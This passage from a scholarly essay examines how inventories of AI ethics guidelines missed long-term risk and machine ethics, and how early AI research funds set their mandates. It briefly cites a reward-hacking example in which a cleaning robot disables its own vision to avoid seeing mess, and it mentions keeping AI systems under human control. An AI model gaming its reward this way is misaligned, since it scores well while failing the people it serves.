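The clearest trace in the inventory by Jobin and colleagues is a remark in the passage on responsibility. They noticed a disagreement over whether people should hold AI accountable "in a human-like manner" or whether humans must always bear the ultimate responsibility. They cite one document for the first view, by Sage, a British business-software company. For the second they cite six, from the Green group in the European Parliament, a British research council, the Australian government, a global federation of trade unions, the Institute of Business Ethics, and COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology. The inventory counts all seven under "responsibility",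 so the total of 60 doesn't show the disagreement.

Accountability is also related to machine ethics but distinct from it. The Andersons needed the robot Nao to work out when to e-mail the doctor, but someone still has to decide whether the robot, the programmer or the clinic is to blame for a bad e-mail.

The team's article and supplement hold three fainter traces:

- In the column for each document's intended audience, the entry for the Japanese society's guidelines is "self (incl AI)". The idea that a machine might be expected to obey a code of ethics survives there as a note about readership.
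- The researchers found almost no definition of dignity in the guidelines. The one specification they report is that dignity belongs to humans and not to robots, and it comes from COMEST.
- Among the technical means of promoting justice they list "explicit normative encoding", citing four documents. This sounds like top-down design. It could equally describe something closer to Moor's cash machine, with a fixed check against discrimination built in.

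Hagendorff knew about machine ethics but chose not to count it. At the start of his method section, he described AI ethics as ranging from the question of how to implement ethical principles in the decision routines of autonomous machines, for which he cited the Andersons, to comprehensive guidelines. He said his paper was mainly about the guidelines. Near the end, he listed machine ethics among the more technical kinds of ethics that he wanted ethicists to move towards if they hoped to influence engineers.

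Hagendorff reported that the guidelines covered robot ethics rarely or not at all and paid little attention to trolley problems. He also found that no guideline discussed in detail where algorithms decide better or worse than people. Danielson had put a similar question to Wallach and Allen, and machine ethicists would need an answer before handing any decision to a machine. One row of Hagendorff's table combines "legislative framework" with "legal status of AI systems" and has ten marks. A mark could mean that the drafters wanted a law on AI or that they had considered whether a machine could be a legal person, and the total does not separate the two.

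The closest topic to machine ethics that Schiff and colleagues describe is "human–robot relationships". They defined it narrowly, as social and emotional ties, so it would cover a guideline about patients who grow fond of a care robot but not one about how the robot should respond when a patient refuses a pill. The description of their data, *AI Ethics Global Document Collection*, also mentions a separate list of ethical concepts outside their topics, which they found in the documents "but not systematically measured".

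### What the samples left out

The researchers had also excluded some documents before counting, and these exclusions affected machine ethics more than superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues left out "traditional principles on robotics", and Fjeld's team also set robotics aside. Schiff and colleagues excluded documents that were mainly about robot ethics, as well as documents on a single application, such as the ethics of autonomous vehicles. People who draft guidelines for vehicles are among the most likely to face the question of what a machine should do when it cannot avoid harming someone.

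Hagendorff excluded guidelines about big data, algorithms or robotics that were not specifically about AI. One of the two works he cited as examples is a 2011 publication by the Andersons. In the published version he admitted that, as a result, his list of issues lacks those connected with robotics. His selection therefore partly explains his finding that guidelines rarely mention robot ethics.

Jobin's team had a looser rule and kept a robotics document if its drafters treated AI as part of robotics. In their remark on accountability, they cite six documents for the view that only humans are ultimately responsible, and three of these have "robot" or "robotics" in the title. The statement about dignity also comes from one of these three. Hagendorff's rule would probably have excluded all three.

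These three documents also show that robotics guidelines did not all support machine ethics. Their drafters wrote about robots to insist that humans were the moral agents. Researchers who left such texts out missed the debate over machine morality, including the case against it.

Corrêa and colleagues concluded from Fjeld's study that leaving out robotics hides its connection with AI. They gave the example of autonomous weapons, which are robots. They included "Robotics Ethics" among the search terms for their own sample.

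Jobin and colleagues excluded books, academic articles, blog posts, laws, official standards and anything by an individual author, and Schiff and colleagues had similar rules. These exclusions are sensible in a study of what organisations officially recommend, but they meant that *Moral Machines*, *Superintelligence* and nearly everything else the two traditions had produced could not be counted.

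Jobin's team did not always code the whole of a document they included. They coded only the section on an AI code from a long House of Lords committee report, only the recommendations from COMEST's report on robotics, and only the "General Principles" from the 2019 edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which Hagendorff put at more than 108,000 words. A document could therefore have contained a chapter on either tradition without affecting the totals, provided that its principles left the subject out.

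Counting several documents from one organisation also distorts the totals. Hagendorff treated four annual reports by the AI Now Institute as separate guidelines, along with two versions of the IEEE's document, so two organisations supplied six of his 22 entries. He therefore counted any topic that AI Now's staff left out as missing four times. Schiff and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the latest version of any document.

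The researchers built on one another's lists, so the agreement between their inventories is not independent confirmation. Later inventories were likely to miss any type of document that early ones had overlooked. Schiff's team checked their collection against Jobin's 84 documents. Hagendorff checked his against a public inventory by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Corrêa's team started from that same inventory, which had 167 documents, and from an online collection of 90 that Zeng's team had built.

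Jobin's team cannot have missed the two traditions merely by looking in the wrong places. Their search began with four web pages that collected links to guidelines. Two of these came from the Future of Life Institute, and a third was a round-up of robotics and AI ethics by the roboticist Alan Winfield.

### What each study could detect

Suppose a drafter had written: "A care robot should weigh a patient's autonomy against harm to her, and its makers must be able to correct any more intelligent successor." The sentence combines the Andersons' project with Bostrom's repair problem. Zeng's original keywords match nothing in it, so only the expanded lists could have picked it up. Jobin's team would probably have tagged "autonomy" and "harm" and added the document to two large totals. Hagendorff would have ignored the sentence in a long document, but in a very short one he might have marked both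 human autonomy and human oversight.

Schiff's team counted a topic only if the relevant keywords appeared or the meaning was unambiguous. Their two scorers would have had to decide whether "more intelligent successor" clearly meant AGI. If they decided it did, they would have counted the second half of the sentence as a remark about AGI. Under the topics described in these studies, the first half would have counted as a remark about the patient, with no record that the robot was doing the weighing.

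| Study | Documents and method | Superintelligence and long-term risk | Machine ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27; keywords for ten topics | Detectable if drafters used a listed word, with no way to tell worry from dismissal | No topic; three positions quoted but not counted; robotics principles left out |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84; free tagging, then eleven principles | No category; relevant passages disappear into broader ones | No category; a remark on accountability and some minor traces; some robotics documents kept |
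| Hagendorff | 15 in the preprint, 22 as published; checklist of issues | No row; reported as absent, although at least two documents in the published sample raise it | No row; robotics guidelines left out |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36; eight themes | No theme of its own; could only appear inside a broader one | No theme of its own; robotics left out |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112; scores from 0 to 2 on 25 topics | Detectable, with the depth of discussion but not the drafters' verdict | Nearest topic limited to emotional ties with robots; robot-ethics documents left out |
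| Corrêa and colleagues | 200; at least 17 principles | Earlier neglect of it was one motive for the study | Better chance of finding it, because the search included robotics ethics |

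## What did the guidelines that mentioned AGI or machine morality say?

Some drafters who raised AGI or machine morality asked people to act on the concern, some argued that it could wait, and others mentioned it without further discussion. Most inventories count all three alike, so one has to read the passages to tell them apart.

At least four of the 22 guidelines in Hagendorff's sample discuss AGI or superintelligence: OpenAI's charter, the Asilomar principles, the Beijing principles and the 2016 White House report. Hagendorff reported that none of the 22 discussed AGI.

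### Documents that asked for action

OpenAI released its charter in the spring of 2018. The Next Web reported the company's goal under the headline *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The charter uses the term AGI twelve times in 441 words and defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system could be AGI without being conscious. OpenAI said it would try to build such systems itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else to do so.

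Most of the commitments are general, such as doing the research needed to make AGI safe, but one is specific. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

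The OpenAI Charter left the company to decide whether a rival had good values, whether it took safety seriously and how likely it was to succeed, and gave no outside body a say. The promise to stop competing would not cover a reckless rival, so OpenAI could keep racing when a race would be most dangerous. The charter also said OpenAI had to stay at the forefront of AI capabilities, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. A possible defense of combining the two commitments is that a promise to stop competing is worth little unless it comes from a serious competitor.

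The Asilomar principles used "value alignment" to describe machines, while the clause in OpenAI's charter uses it to describe the organisation that builds them. The charter does not mention machines that make moral decisions. By 2026 OpenAI had new principles that mention AGI only twice, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and several research institutes endorsed them the same day. The last of the 15 principles, "Long-term Planning", calls for continuing research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence and recommends considering "strategic designs" that would keep AI beneficial in the future.

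The lead drafter, Yi Zeng, had helped to measure this gap the year before, in an inventory in which he and his colleagues recommended this kind of planning. They also wanted drafters to consider future AI as well as humans, but that has no clear counterpart in the Beijing text, in which AI serves humanity.

The clause is mildly worded. Research "should be encouraged" and designs "should be considered", but the drafters did not specify who should do either or who would pay. Hagendorff noted that China's Ministry of Science and Technology backed the principles, which gives the request more weight. But the ministry's support for the list of 15 principles does not necessarily mean it would fund the last one.

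The participants at Asilomar used firmer language. Their longer-term principles state that planning for existential risks and strict control of self-improving systems "must" happen, although they also left open who should do this. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a resolution of the California Legislature, includes all five longer-term principles.

### The White House report

The fourth document, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is harder to classify. The US government published it in October 2016 as a report of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report usually calls AGI "General AI".

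The 2016 White House report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence" described the idea of an intelligence explosion, which in the worst version would leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It linked this scenario to science fiction and to recent statements by influential industry leaders. It also described a more positive view, attributed to many researchers, of intelligent systems working as people's helpers and teammates.

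The 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent General AI "should have little impact on current policy". One reason was that the private-sector experts consulted for the report agreed that General AI was at least decades away. Its covering letter called General AI very unlikely within 20 years.

The staff's other reason was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They argued that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to tackle the milder ones already present in security, privacy and safety, while also funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

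This works well for some measures. A designer who makes a care robot easy to correct helps today's patient and learns something about correcting more capable machines. But it doesn't work for measures that make sense only if the fears are justified. Nobody who worried only about privacy and faulty products would have written the Asilomar principle on self-improving AI, or OpenAI's promise to stop competing. The council's staff could reply that neither belonged in federal policy in 2016 if General AI was decades away, but then their policy argument depends on when General AI will arrive.

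The staff's own evidence on timing was mixed. In a survey they cited, half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level General AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries from now. The staff also noted that early forecasters had been far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put General AI about 20 years away.

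That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who announces that General AI is near, and some reason to distrust a confident claim that it is far off. Another review the staff cited found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss.

Perhaps for this reason, the staff wanted the government to keep watch. They had asked researchers at their workshops how officials could recognise that General AI might be approaching, and got three kinds of answer:

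- One system could do a wider range of loosely defined tasks. A robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning would be a milestone.
- One method could do work that had previously required several.
- Researchers could solve a specific technical problem. They most often named transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned in one task to another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn much more quickly to write poetry in Russian.

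Three of the recommendations follow from this. The council's subcommittee on AI should track such milestones and report on them to senior officials. The government should watch for them in other countries. Companies should keep the government informed of their progress, including whether a milestone was likely soon. The staff warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

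In their report, the White House staff rejected superintelligence as a reason to change policy at the time, the position Schiff and colleagues found most common among drafters who discussed the subject. Yet the staff gave a named body a continuing task. They came closer to creating a mandate than the participants at Asilomar and the drafters in Beijing, who took the concern more seriously but assigned it to nobody.

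The staff also took up part of the older argument without connecting it to superintelligence. In their safety chapter, they quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues. One example is a cleaning robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision. Like the robot that counts doses swallowed, it could score well without serving its purpose. The staff presented this as a problem for engineers and compared it to safety work on aircraft and power plants.

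### What drafters wrote about moral machines

None of these four documents has a principle in favor of machines that make moral decisions. The White House staff came close to the subject in a passage on self-driving cars. They wrote that a skilled driver may cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident, so obeying every traffic law may not be enough for a car. A machine ethicist would see a conflict of duties here, like the one between a patient's autonomy and her welfare, but the staff treated it as a problem of rare cases that carmakers have to include in the training data.

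Some speakers at the White House workshops wanted a theory of accountability for people who delegate decisions to machines. One compared AI to government agencies. The public delegates decisions to agencies because of their expertise, but only within legal limits and under oversight. On that model, whoever delegates a decision remains responsible for it.

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence made the boldest statement about machine morality. Article 9 of its 2017 ethical guidelines required AI to follow the previous eight articles "in the same manner as the members" before it could become a member or "quasi-member" of society.

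The society's ethics committee wrote those eight articles for researchers, and some suit a machine better than others. A care robot could respect a patient's privacy, and under Article 7 it would have to warn people of a danger, much as Nao e-mails the doctor. Under Article 5 it would acknowledge a responsibility for keeping AI under control, presumably including itself. Under Article 8, members always strive for self-improvement. A machine that took this literally would be doing what the participants at Asilomar had wanted to put under strict control a month earlier, which the committee almost certainly didn't intend.

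The phrase "in the same manner" also sets a high standard. Moor's cash machine does the right thing because its designers left it no alternative, but people don't follow a code that way. A machine that complied as members do would have to be at least an explicit ethical agent, able to work out what the articles require in a new situation. In the preamble, the committee asked researchers to act according to their own conscience, and if the machine needs one too, it might have to be a full ethical agent.

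Yutaka Matsuo (2017), who chaired the committee, explained that Article 9 was meant to make people ask what it means to be a member of society, and what it would mean for an AI to comply with a code of ethics. He described the guidelines as reflexive, because they apply to the things that people make by following them, and compared this to Asimov's laws. He thought many people in Japan could easily imagine AI as a member of society because they had grown up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon. He also mentioned the discussion in the European Union about legal personhood for robots.

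Matsuo added that the committee had no immediate plans to enforce any of the guidelines, for instance by checking submitted papers or research projects against them. Article 9 is worded as a demand, but the committee's purpose was to prompt discussion. Machine ethicists had been trying to answer Matsuo's question about compliance for over a decade, but neither the article nor his explanation refers to their work.

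IBM took the opposite view a month earlier. According to the company, its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented its principles at the World Economic Forum in January 2017. According to the principle on purpose, AI exists to augment human intelligence, and cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". IBM based this on science as well as principle, and added that its systems will and should remain under human control.

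IBM's claim about consciousness and "independent agency" rules out less than it seems to. Moor's explicit ethical agents do not need consciousness, and Nao decides when to tell the doctor without it. Bostrom's argument does not need it either, because a robot only has to compare outcomes to protect its dose count. "Independent agency" is the more important half of the claim, but it is ambiguous. If it means choosing one's own ultimate goals, neither machine ethics nor Bostrom's argument requires it. If it means acting without a person approving each step, machines were already doing that in 2017. IBM also combined its prediction with a rule that machines should stay under control, which there would be little need for if they could never become independent.

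The IEEE's 2017 draft, which Zeng and colleagues quote, says that machines should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control" and should not have rights equal to human rights for the foreseeable future. This rule concerns a machine's standing and is compatible with machine ethics, since the Andersons' robot weighs duties but is still subordinate to the doctor who sets its schedule.

The last passage concerns what philosophers call moral patients, beings whose interests count, whereas machine ethics is about machines as moral agents, which can act rightly or wrongly. The 2017 draft of the Montréal Declaration, written at the University of Montréal, aimed to promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", defined as any able to feel pleasure, pain or emotions. The first principle of the final version, the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*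 (2018), covers "all sentient beings".

The draft's definition is wide enough to include a machine that could feel, if one were ever built, but it does not mention machines, and animals are the more obvious beneficiaries. The first requirement under the final principle is for AI to help individuals improve their living conditions, health and working conditions. None of the headings of the ten principles mentions AGI or the morality of machines.

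### Correcting the count

| Document | What the drafters wrote | What they did with the concern | In Hagendorff's sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Superintelligence should have little effect on current policy | Dismissed it as a reason to change policy; asked for monitoring and research | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles, 2017 | Plan for existential risk; strictly control self-improving AI | Asked for action, from nobody in particular | Yes |
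| OpenAI, charter, 2018 | Make AGI safe; help a careful rival that is about to succeed | Committed itself to action | Yes |
| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2019 | Encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Asked for action, in mild terms | Yes |
| Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2017 | AI must follow the society's code as members do | Demanded moral conduct from machines, in order to start a discussion | No |
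| IBM, 2017 | Machines will not attain consciousness or independent agency | Dismissed the idea of machines as independent agents | No |
| IEEE, 2017 draft | Machines should stay subordinate to human judgment | Took a position against equal rights for machines | No; he used the 2016 and 2019 versions |
| Montréal Declaration, 2018 | AI should serve the well-being of all sentient beings | Left room for sentient machines without naming them | Yes |

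At least four of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines, or 18%, therefore discuss AGI or superintelligence. All four count under his own rule, which excludes passing mentions. The White House report devotes several paragraphs of its 22,787 words to the subject. The other three documents are under 800 words long, and each has at least one whole principle on it. Only three of the four use the term AGI or "General AI", because the Asilomar principles refer to superintelligence instead.

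Four is a minimum, because only those four documents were checked, and by Hagendorff's word counts they contain about 7% of the roughly 346,000 words in the sample. The IEEE's two documents contain another 43%, so they are an obvious place to look for a fifth.

The figure also depends on which documents are in the sample. Hagendorff left out documents that refer to only one country, including the House of Lords report of 2018. He made exceptions for the White House report, the Beijing principles and the EU guidelines, because he considered their governments the three AI superpowers. Without those exceptions he would have had 19 guidelines, and two of them, from Asilomar and OpenAI, would still have contradicted his claim.

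If Hagendorff's table had included a row for AGI, its four marks would have tied it with certification of AI products and put it above protection for whistleblowers, cultural differences and the hidden costs of AI. His description of OpenAI's charter may help explain why he overlooked AGI. He called the charter "several short principles for the ethical use of AI", the same words he used for the lists from Google and DeepMind.

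His separate claim that no guideline in the sample discusses machine consciousness holds up better. IBM's denial does not contradict it, because he used a later IBM document. The Montréal Declaration comes closest to being an exception, but to count as one it would have had to mention machines among the beings that might feel.

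## Did the new institutes and funds include long-term risk in their mandates?

Founding an institute takes more commitment than adding a line to a guideline, because someone has to name research topics, hire staff and secure funding. Between December 2015 and January 2017, universities and donors announced two research centres with long-term risk in their mandates and a $27 million fund whose mandate did not include it. None of the three set out to study machine ethics under that name, though one of the centres and the fund took up some of its questions.

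### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

The University of Cambridge announced this centre in early December 2015. According to the news release shared in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million, just over $15 million, for ten years of research on the opportunities and challenges of AI "in the long-term". Huw Price, a philosopher, and Zoubin Ghahramani led the centre from Cambridge. Bostrom led a branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan one at Imperial College London, and Russell one at Berkeley.

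The centre was closely tied to Cambridge's existing Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* names Tallinn, who also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as the older centre's funder. The older centre's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the new centre would build on the older one's work on the dangers of very capable AI and put those dangers "in a broader context". That context included different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones.

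The founders and their hosts described the Leverhulme Centre's scope slightly differently. Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* announced research into AI's "long-term impacts", and introduced it with the prospect of machines that reach human-level intelligence and might then surpass it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's web page, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, promised to explore challenges "both short and long term". Both descriptions include superintelligence, but the second would allow almost any research on AI.

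None of the themes in these announcements is how a machine should make moral decisions. The closest is autonomous weapons, because anyone who studies them has to ask whether a machine should make moral decisions at all.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell launched his own centre at Berkeley less than nine months later. Its founding grant, $5,555,550 over five years, is dated 29 August (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Before the centre opened, Open Philanthropy (2016) had written that it recommended the grant as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", one of its focus areas within global catastrophic risks. Its staff hoped that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. They also thought Russell was more focused on the risks that concerned them than any other mainstream academic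 of similar seniority they knew of.

At the launch, Russell said that "AI systems must remain under human control." TerraSwarm (2016), a research project that shared an investigator with the centre, published his remarks on its blog.

Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the centre might study:

- Machines could learn people's values from several sources at once, such as text and video. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches behaviour and infers the goal behind it.
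- Designers might have to give a machine goals that contain partly defined terms. The examples are "health" and "death".
- Human value systems have a structure that researchers could describe, allowing for people's inconsistency and limited powers of reasoning.
- There are also conceptual questions, such as what an ideal value system would be like, how to trade off one person's values against another's, and whether values stay stable over the long term.

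Some of this is very close to machine ethics. In the Andersons' design, a doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do, so the robot never had to decide what counted as harm. A machine told to protect a patient's health would need to know whether a longer life with constant nausea is healthier than a shorter one without it, and the patient and her doctor might disagree. Conitzer's team also wanted to settle trade-offs among people, using social choice theory.

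The Center for Human-Compatible AI included machine ethics in its mandate as a set of sub-problems in keeping AI safe. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, wrote that the centre would train machines to understand what a human really wants, instead of relying only on their initial programming. Such a machine would act on people's values without having to work out which of them were right.

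Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on, but the founding grant averaged $1.1 million a year. He also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (presumably for the Berkeley branch of the Cambridge centre), but Open Philanthropy understood that he had already allocated most of this money or soon would. Its staff gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of their technical advisers.

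### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

The largest fund, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, had the shortest time horizon. A group of American donors announced it on 10 January 2017. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, each pledged $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, pledged $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta pledged $1 million each. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society were to be the "anchor" institutions.

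The launch text, Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), lists five issues the fund might address, none of which is superintelligence or catastrophe. One is what controls people need "to minimize AI's potential harm to society", which is broad enough to cover Bostrom's worry. But the harms the donors and their partners had in mind were already happening. They mentioned the news people see, the loans they qualify for, criminal justice, and machines that perpetuate human biases.

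Another of the five issues, "Ethical design", is ambiguous. The donors asked how to build technologies that "consider ethical frameworks and moral values". Taken literally, this describes Moor's explicit ethical agents, but the donors more likely meant that designers should consider those frameworks and values.

Some journalists assumed that any such fund must be about a machine takeover. Inverse covered the launch under the headline *LinkedIn's Co-Founder Wants to Stop Bad A.I. From Taking Over*. The donors instead associated themselves with groups such as the Partnership on AI and AI Now, which were among the five other recent contributors they named in Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*. They left out the Future of Life Institute and the centres led by Price and Russell.

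The fund's managers soon made the near-term focus explicit on their website, *The Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, which described three "near-term arenas": AI and justice, the quality of information, and "autonomy and interaction". Under the last of these, the managers asked what moral intuitions people bring to their dealings with autonomous systems, and how designers might integrate those intuitions into the systems "on a technical level". This is a machine ethics question, very close to the one Conitzer's team had proposed to answer two years earlier.

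The terms of the grants also favoured near-term work. John Bracken of the Knight Foundation told TechCrunch that discussion of AI was "no longer a far-off, speculative thing" and that every grant had deliverables planned for the next twelve months (the Media Lab reposted the article as *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*). That schedule suits a court case, a workshop or a data tool much better than research on superintelligence. It doesn't rule such research out, since the Future of Life Institute's grantees had produced plenty of papers on two- and three-year grants.

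### Who received the money

The fund, by then called the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, ran from 2017 to 2022. The Miami Foundation, which managed the money, contracted the consultancy Caribou Digital to evaluate it, and Etulain, Barry and Horváth carried out the evaluation in 2022. They reported that the fund raised $26 million, rather than the $27 million announced, a difference explained by the absence of Pallotta's pledge from their list of donors. The Initiative paid out $23,325,884 to 39 grantees.

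The two anchors received 62% of this, $8.3 million for the Berkman Klein Center and $6.2 million for the Media Lab. Another $8.1 million went out in 29 grants to organisations that the Initiative's director, Tim Hwang, and the anchors found through their own networks. The Initiative awarded only $750,000, about 3%, through an open call, which was for projects on AI and the news. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, had awarded its 2015 money through open competition.

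Outside the anchors, these were some of the larger grants:

- The Markup received $750,000 to start a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology.
- Harvard's Shorenstein Center received $700,000, mainly for research on media manipulation.
- AI Now received $662,000. It held a symposium in 2017 and developed algorithmic impact assessments, a procedure by which public agencies examine a system's effects and answer for them.
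- The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts received $500,000 and campaigned against government use of face surveillance.
- The University of California, Berkeley, received $400,000 for research on how to "align" decision-making systems with fairness and explainability.

The last grant went to the same university as Russell's centre and used his word, "aligned". For the Initiative's grantees, an aligned system treated loan applicants or defendants fairly and could explain its decisions. Russell was also thinking of systems that might one day be too capable for people to correct.

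Long-term risk is almost absent from the results. The evaluators listed 256 publications, talks and other products, and none of the titles mentions superintelligence, AGI or existential risk. Strict selection probably doesn't explain this, because about three dozen entries are one reporter's articles for the Seattle Times. The Initiative came closest with a $250,000 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for work that included surveys of AI experts' opinions and forecasts.

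Machine ethics fared better than long-term risk. Researchers at the Media Lab had already built Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it must endanger either its passengers or certain pedestrians. The site had collected 2.5 million responses when the fund launched. The Initiative then supported the project, and *Nature* published the results in 2018. The team counted 115 pieces of media coverage. According to the evaluators, a member of the German commission on autonomous vehicles called the research important to the drafting of the commission's ethical guidelines.

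Like Conitzer's team, the Media Lab researchers asked ordinary people for their judgments, but about a much narrower choice. A majority vote on whom a car should hit cannot establish that the car ought to follow it. Some of the philosophers on the evaluators' list were sceptical of the whole framing. John Basl and Jeff Behrends titled one of their papers "Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles". Basl also wrote with Joseph Bowen about AI as a holder of moral rights, a question about moral patients.

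None of this work produced a machine that makes moral decisions. The evaluators list 21 AI products that grantees built or improved, most of them for checking facts, finding bots or inspecting data. The closest to the Andersons' robot is SepsisWatch, an iPad app that displays a patient's risk of developing sepsis but does not decide what to do about it.

### What lasted

Most of the evidence on lasting effects comes from the grantees themselves. Etulain and colleagues completed 30 interviews, 25 of them with grantees, and received replies from only eight of the 37 organisations they surveyed. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing officials or companies, and ten linked a specific change in policy or practice to their work. Seven grantees, which had received 6% of the money, reported nothing beyond their own outputs.

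A few of the effects have better support. Amazon added a test for bias to one of its machine learning products and publicly credited three Oxford researchers whom the Initiative had supported. According to AI Now, the Canadian government proposed to require impact assessments under its standard for automated decisions, and it now describes the practice on its website. The civil liberties campaigners in Massachusetts helped win local bans on face surveillance, though the evaluators count eight bans in one place and the campaigners count seven in another.

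The Initiative also gave $166,714 to FAT ML, a small annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency held alongside the main machine learning conferences. The workshop became a separate conference, now called FAccT and affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery. One of its organisers, surveyed for the evaluation, credited such events with making the subject legitimate in technical fields that had not taken it seriously. Open Philanthropy had wanted the same legitimacy for AI safety when it gave Russell's centre more than thirty times as much money.

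Several projects outgrew the Initiative. The Markup had raised $25 million by the end of its grant. DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, moved to Stanford, and CivilServant, which runs experiments with online communities, moved to Cornell. The anchor institutions' own courses on AI ethics seem to have stopped. The evaluators also found no official effort to bring the funded projects together, so having the same funder gave AI Now's staff no particular reason to meet GovAI's.

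### Did the mandates follow the funders?

The table compares what these bodies' founders or funders said at or near the start. AI Now's row covers only what the Ethics and Governance Fund paid it to do. The Partnership on AI's row relies on the evaluators' partial quotation of its charter.

| Body | Date | Money and funder | Stated themes | Long-term risk? | Machine morality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
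| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | December 2015 | £10 million over ten years, Leverhulme Trust | Short- and long-term challenges of AI; kinds of intelligence; responsible development; autonomous weapons | Yes | Not a named theme |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5.56 million over five years, Open Philanthropy | Value alignment; the structure of human values | Yes, as the funder's stated reason | In part, through ideal value systems and trade-offs among people |
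| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | Founded by Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft | Ethics, fairness, inclusivity, transparency, privacy, interoperability | Not in the part quoted | Not in the part quoted |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | January 2017 | $27 million pledged by Hoffman, Omidyar Network, Knight and others | Accountability, fairness, ethical design, wider participation | No | Ambiguous at launch; later, building public intuitions into autonomous systems |
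| AI Now, as a grantee | 2017 | $662,000 in all from the fund | Bias, data collection, health care | No | No |

Each body may have studied whatever its funder cared about. Open Philanthropy had a programme on catastrophic risk and paid for a centre that studies it. The Knight Foundation invests in journalism, and Omidyar Network in governance and citizen engagement. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, MIT Media Lab's announcement of the first grants, lists the initial core areas as media and information quality, social and criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles.

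Autonomous vehicles don't fit the donors' interests as well. The Media Lab already had Moral Machine, which suggests that a recipient brought in this area and the machine ethics that came with it. The Leverhulme Trust is a harder case for the hypothesis. Price described the Cambridge plan as an ambitious "proposal" that brought together some of the best minds, including Bostrom and Russell, who had been arguing for work on long-term risk for years. The concern with long-term risk seems to have come from the applicants the Trust funded.

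Open Philanthropy's staff chose Russell because he was already concerned about long-term risk. The grant made the centre possible; the staff understood that he would not have announced one without substantial new money.

The Leverhulme Centre, which had two funders, is a better test. It received a grant in the Ethics and Governance Fund's first round, which eventually came to $252,291. The Cambridge researchers used the money for workshops on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand a system's decisions, and not to study human-level AI. The European Union's new data protection law had made interpretability urgent. The evaluators' list of publications includes papers on interpretability and fairness by Ghahramani, the centre's co-leader, and Adrian Weller. In 2015 Weller had won money from the Future of Life Institute to study AI agents that police other AI agents.

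The centre's mandate had not changed, and Weller presumably still had the concerns he had in 2015, but the project reflected the funder's priorities. A broad mandate like Cambridge's is therefore only weak evidence of how much long-term work went on under it, because staff could take money for near-term work and stay within the mandate.

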